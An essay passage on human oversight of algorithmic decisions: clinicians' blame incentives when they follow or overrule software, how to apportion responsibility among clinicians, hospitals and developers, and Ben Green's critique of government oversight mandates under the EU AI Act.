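If the two kinds of blame are equal, the threshold is one half, and the clinician follows the program whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If overruling it wrongly brings three times as much blame as following it wrongly, the threshold falls to a quarter, and the clinician accepts some answers that are probably wrong because following the program is easier to defend. The threshold rises to three-quarters if following it wrongly brings three times as much blame as overruling it wrongly, and the clinician then rejects many answers that are probably right. These numbers are assumed, and most clinicians care about more than blame, but the EDPS reports that fear of blame influences some people.

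Making clinicians more accountable is therefore useful only if they answer equally for both mistakes. Accountability also doesn't give them the time or information they need. A hospital that gives a radiologist ten seconds per image has made a decision about safety, as has a developer that knows its software fails on certain scanners and tells no one. A fairer rule would hold clinicians to what a competent colleague could have noticed in the same conditions, and hold the hospital responsible for those conditions and the developer for the software. Lawton and colleagues' objection is much stronger when the clinician could not have recognized the error than when the evidence was plainly visible on the image.

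### The case against oversight mandates, and for them

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, for example in courts and welfare offices. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight. He also argues that promising it makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

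Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

Rather than simply removing the human overseers, Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives review the plan. A good safety case does much the same for a ship's officer. Green's process would be slow and expensive, and an agency might give up on a useful but modest tool.

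The article *Better together* collects the main reasons for keeping people involved: people can correct bias and error, be held accountable where a machine cannot, and bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. It concludes that the AI Act only partly puts these aims into practice. The evidence that people correct bias and error varies by task. Holding a person accountable risks creating a moral crumple zone unless that person also has the power to change the outcome.

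Green's criticism is weakest against the third reason. Much of the evidence against human oversight concerns people who have to notice an error unprompted among hundreds of correct results. When a welfare official hears a complaint, however, the claimant has already pointed to the error and can supply facts the algorithm never had. The official still needs time, information and authority, but does not need to stay vigilant. A legislature could reasonably keep a right to have a person reconsider a decision while refusing to count routine human approval as a safeguard until someone has tested it.
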